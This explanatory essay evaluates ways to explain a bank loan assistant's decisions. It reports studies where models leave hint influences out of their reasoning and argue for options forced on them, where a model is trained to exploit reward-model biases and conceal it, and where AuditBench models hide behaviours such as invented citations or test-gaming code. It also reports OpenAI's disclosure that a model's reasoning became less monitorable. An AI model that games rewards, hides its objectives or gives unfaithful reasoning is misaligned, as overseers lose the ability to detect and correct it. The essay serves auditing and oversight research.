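| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged (one AI judge) | Acknowledged (keywords first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
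| The grading software expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion arises because the keyword method passes reasoning that mentions the professor and then presents an independent calculation, whereas the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The choice of method can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the twelve models with the single judge (68.3%) and first with the keyword method (98.9%).

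The 2026 rates don't show that written reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's, a difference he attributes to more explicit hints, looser judging and possible updates to the model. These rates, like the faithfulness metrics for feature attributions, are hard to interpret without the details of the test.

The rule for counting switches is also imperfect, because a model may change its answer to a hard question by chance. A model that acknowledges planted hints may still leave out influences that nobody thought to plant. But the low rates for social pressure are relevant to the bank, because if the officer writes "I think we should refuse", the assistant may agree with her and give only financial reasons.

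### Reasons on request

Loan officers and applicants often see only the model's final answer. Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint in their answers. A simpler explanation is that his prompt told them to select exactly one option, and a one-letter answer has no room to mention a hint. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually not have learned that the hint influenced it.

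Asking the model to justify its answer doesn't solve this, because language models can argue for choices they didn't make. In an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. The researchers then forced its reply to begin with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option.

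However, the simple reports a model gives when asked can depend on what is happening inside it. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it named rugby. But naming a sport is much easier than identifying which of a hundred sentences in a loan file led to a refusal.

A language model can also put another model's explanation into words, as Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) propose in *Explainability in Context*. Herrera gives the example of a refused loan. The SHAP values are −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. When the applicant asks about a higher income, the assistant replies that an income of about $43,000 would probably lead to approval.

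That figure cannot come from the four attributions. Someone would have to rerun the loan model to get it, and nothing in the example indicates that the assistant did. Its first reply also leaves out the debt. A bank could avoid the invented figures by making the assistant run the loan model for every "what if" question and save the result.

Conversation may also make people trust an explanation too much. Herrera describes a study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju that compared conversational explanations with a traditional dashboard. Conversation slightly improved users' trust and sense of understanding but significantly increased overreliance, particularly when a language model ran the conversation.

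### Reading the model's internal activity

Internal analysis doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. At each layer of its network, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Gurnee and colleagues translate activations into words with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation would, on average, affect what the model writes at that point or later:

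$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The readout is the highest-scoring tokens.

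In one test, the model had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The readouts showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the text. This method might reveal something in the file that the loan assistant reacted to but didn't write down.

The lens covers only part of what the model does. The component it can express never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic writes in its summary that this component isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "missed payment" would not appear as one entry. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.

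A component that accounts for a small share of the variance can still strongly affect the model's answers. When the researchers swapped one concept for another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials if they changed only the component the lens can express, compared with 5% if they changed only the rest. Suppressing that component also made the model worse at complex reasoning, which is what a bank would most want explained.

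The amount of computing required seems manageable. In a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, 8,000 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one readout takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, and producing a token takes about 70 billion. Reading 25 layers at every token would therefore add about 40% to the computing, while checking a few positions would add very little.

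Interpreting the results probably takes more work than producing them. A 300-token recommendation read at 25 layers gives 7,500 ranked lists of words, and someone has to decide which matter. Herrera cites a survey in which Rai and colleagues identify this dependence on human interpreters as an obstacle to analysing the internals of large models. They also warn that researchers tend to study what is easy to analyse and have no standard measure of how faithful their findings are.

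### What developers publish about written reasoning

AI companies supervise their models using the models' written reasoning, often with software that reads it and flags problems. They therefore care about monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect unwanted behaviour from the reasoning. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, because reasoning that omits some influences can still reveal a harmful plan.

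In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, a longer safety document quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI says the finding rests largely on adversarial tests.

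OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks. The overview doesn't state how much the flags depended on the model's written reasoning. If the monitors relied partly on it, some of the drop could be due to reasoning that reveals less.

Publishing the decline is good governance because a bank that uses the model can learn that the model's written reasoning has become a weaker check. The overview also calls preserving monitorability a core research goal and acknowledges that auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning are needed. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

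However, the overview sets no minimum that a model must reach before release, whereas the bank's file on the loan explanations includes a threshold and names an owner who can delay the launch. Publishing a decline informs customers, but without a threshold no one knows when it should stop a release.

The decline was partly foreseeable. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had co-signed a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further in making reasoning less readable. A useful standard would have to specify the tests as well as the pass mark. Otherwise, companies could report scores as far apart as DeepSeek-R1's 39%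 and 74.8% simply because they used different tests.

The bank could ask its provider for monitorability results with every new version of the model. It should also repeat its own hint tests after each update, because an update can make the written reasoning less informative even while making the recommendations more accurate.

### Audits for a planted objective

Auditors of language models have also used planted faults, as did the researchers who pasted a hospital tag onto X-rays. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model that the software scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

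Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Anthropic says the teams' techniques included analysis of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into components that people can often label. The experiment compared auditors who could inspect the model's internals with auditors who could only query it, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

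Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same task to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. In one successful case, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

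*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

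| What the agent could use | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | queries | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from another auditing program | queries | 30.9% |
| Chat and varied texts for the model to continue | queries with control of the format | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model's replies | queries with control of the format | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the model's activations towards honesty | internals | 22.3% |

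The most successful tools used a second AI model to write many different prompts. Without the second model, the agent did no better with text continuation than with chat alone, partly because it never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs.

Tools that needed access to the model's internals helped only with some models. The five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat. On the hardest group of models, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

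Some internal tools produced useful evidence that the agent then did not use. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed components related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted behaviours came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than faults that develop gradually. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A more capable investigator, however, might make better use of the same evidence.

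The Jacobian lens came after AuditBench, but Gurnee and colleagues tried it on the model from the four-team audit, which had a hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring tokens even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and they never appeared there for a version of the model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers already knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know might have ignored them, because they appeared among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

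Outsiders can check the lens itself on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. To check a readout from a closed model such as Claude, outsiders would need access to its internals. Some methods also require access to a second model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* looks for hidden behaviour by comparing a model with a reference version.

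### Herrera's case for governance-ready explanations

Herrera argues that explanations of language models should be "governance-ready", meaning that they can serve as legal documents, regulatory filings and audit records. He doesn't expect these models to become fully transparent, so he wants institutions to manage the remaining opacity with logs, explanations suited to each reader, and ways to challenge a decision. He also wants developers to build models from parts that auditors can inspect separately, and he treats analysis of a model's internals as part of the infrastructure for oversight.

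He distinguishes between faithfulness to the model and truthfulness, which means matching the facts, and an explanation should have both. Suppose the assistant recommended refusal because of the officer's opinion, but explained the recommendation by correctly stating that the applicant had missed a payment. That explanation would be truthful but not faithful, and a fact-checker would not catch the problem.

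The results are less favourable to his idea of using explanations as audit records. If the bank filed the assistant's written reasoning, the record could omit an influence that changed the recommendation, as happened in 30% of the cases in Young's test. Internal analysis isn't yet reliable enough to identify these omissions, since the tools in AuditBench often failed to help and sometimes made the audit worse. Herrera acknowledges that his paper is conceptual and doesn't evaluate any working system.

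He also suggests that future models could assemble their own explanations by selecting different modules for different readers. This might make explanations easier to understand, but auditors would then have to check why the model selected one explanation over another.

His case for logs is much stronger, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. The bank can record which documents the assistant opened, what it searched for, what each tool returned and which version of the model was running. If the assistant looked up the wrong employer, the log would show the search, whatever reasons the assistant gave afterwards.

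With such a log in place, the three kinds of explanation compare as follows:

| Explanation | Practicality | Governance | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | moderate: gives the officer leads to check, but can omit decisive influences | moderate: OpenAI publishes results, but there is no common test or minimum | moderate: outsiders can run hint tests if the provider shows the full text |
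| Reasons on request | poor as evidence, though easy to read | poor: a fluent justification doesn't show which reasons the bank actually applied | moderate: outsiders can test specific claims by changing the file and rerunning the model |
| Internal analysis | poor for single refusals, promising for specialists who study the whole model | poor: researchers have no standard measure of faithfulness | mixed: outsiders need the model's internals, and the tools help with some models only |

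None of the three is reliable enough for the bank to base a refusal letter on it alone. It is safer to keep the credit decision in the small loan model and have the assistant only extract facts from documents, with a quotation for each one. The officer can then check each quotation against the bank statement without knowing why the assistant chose it.
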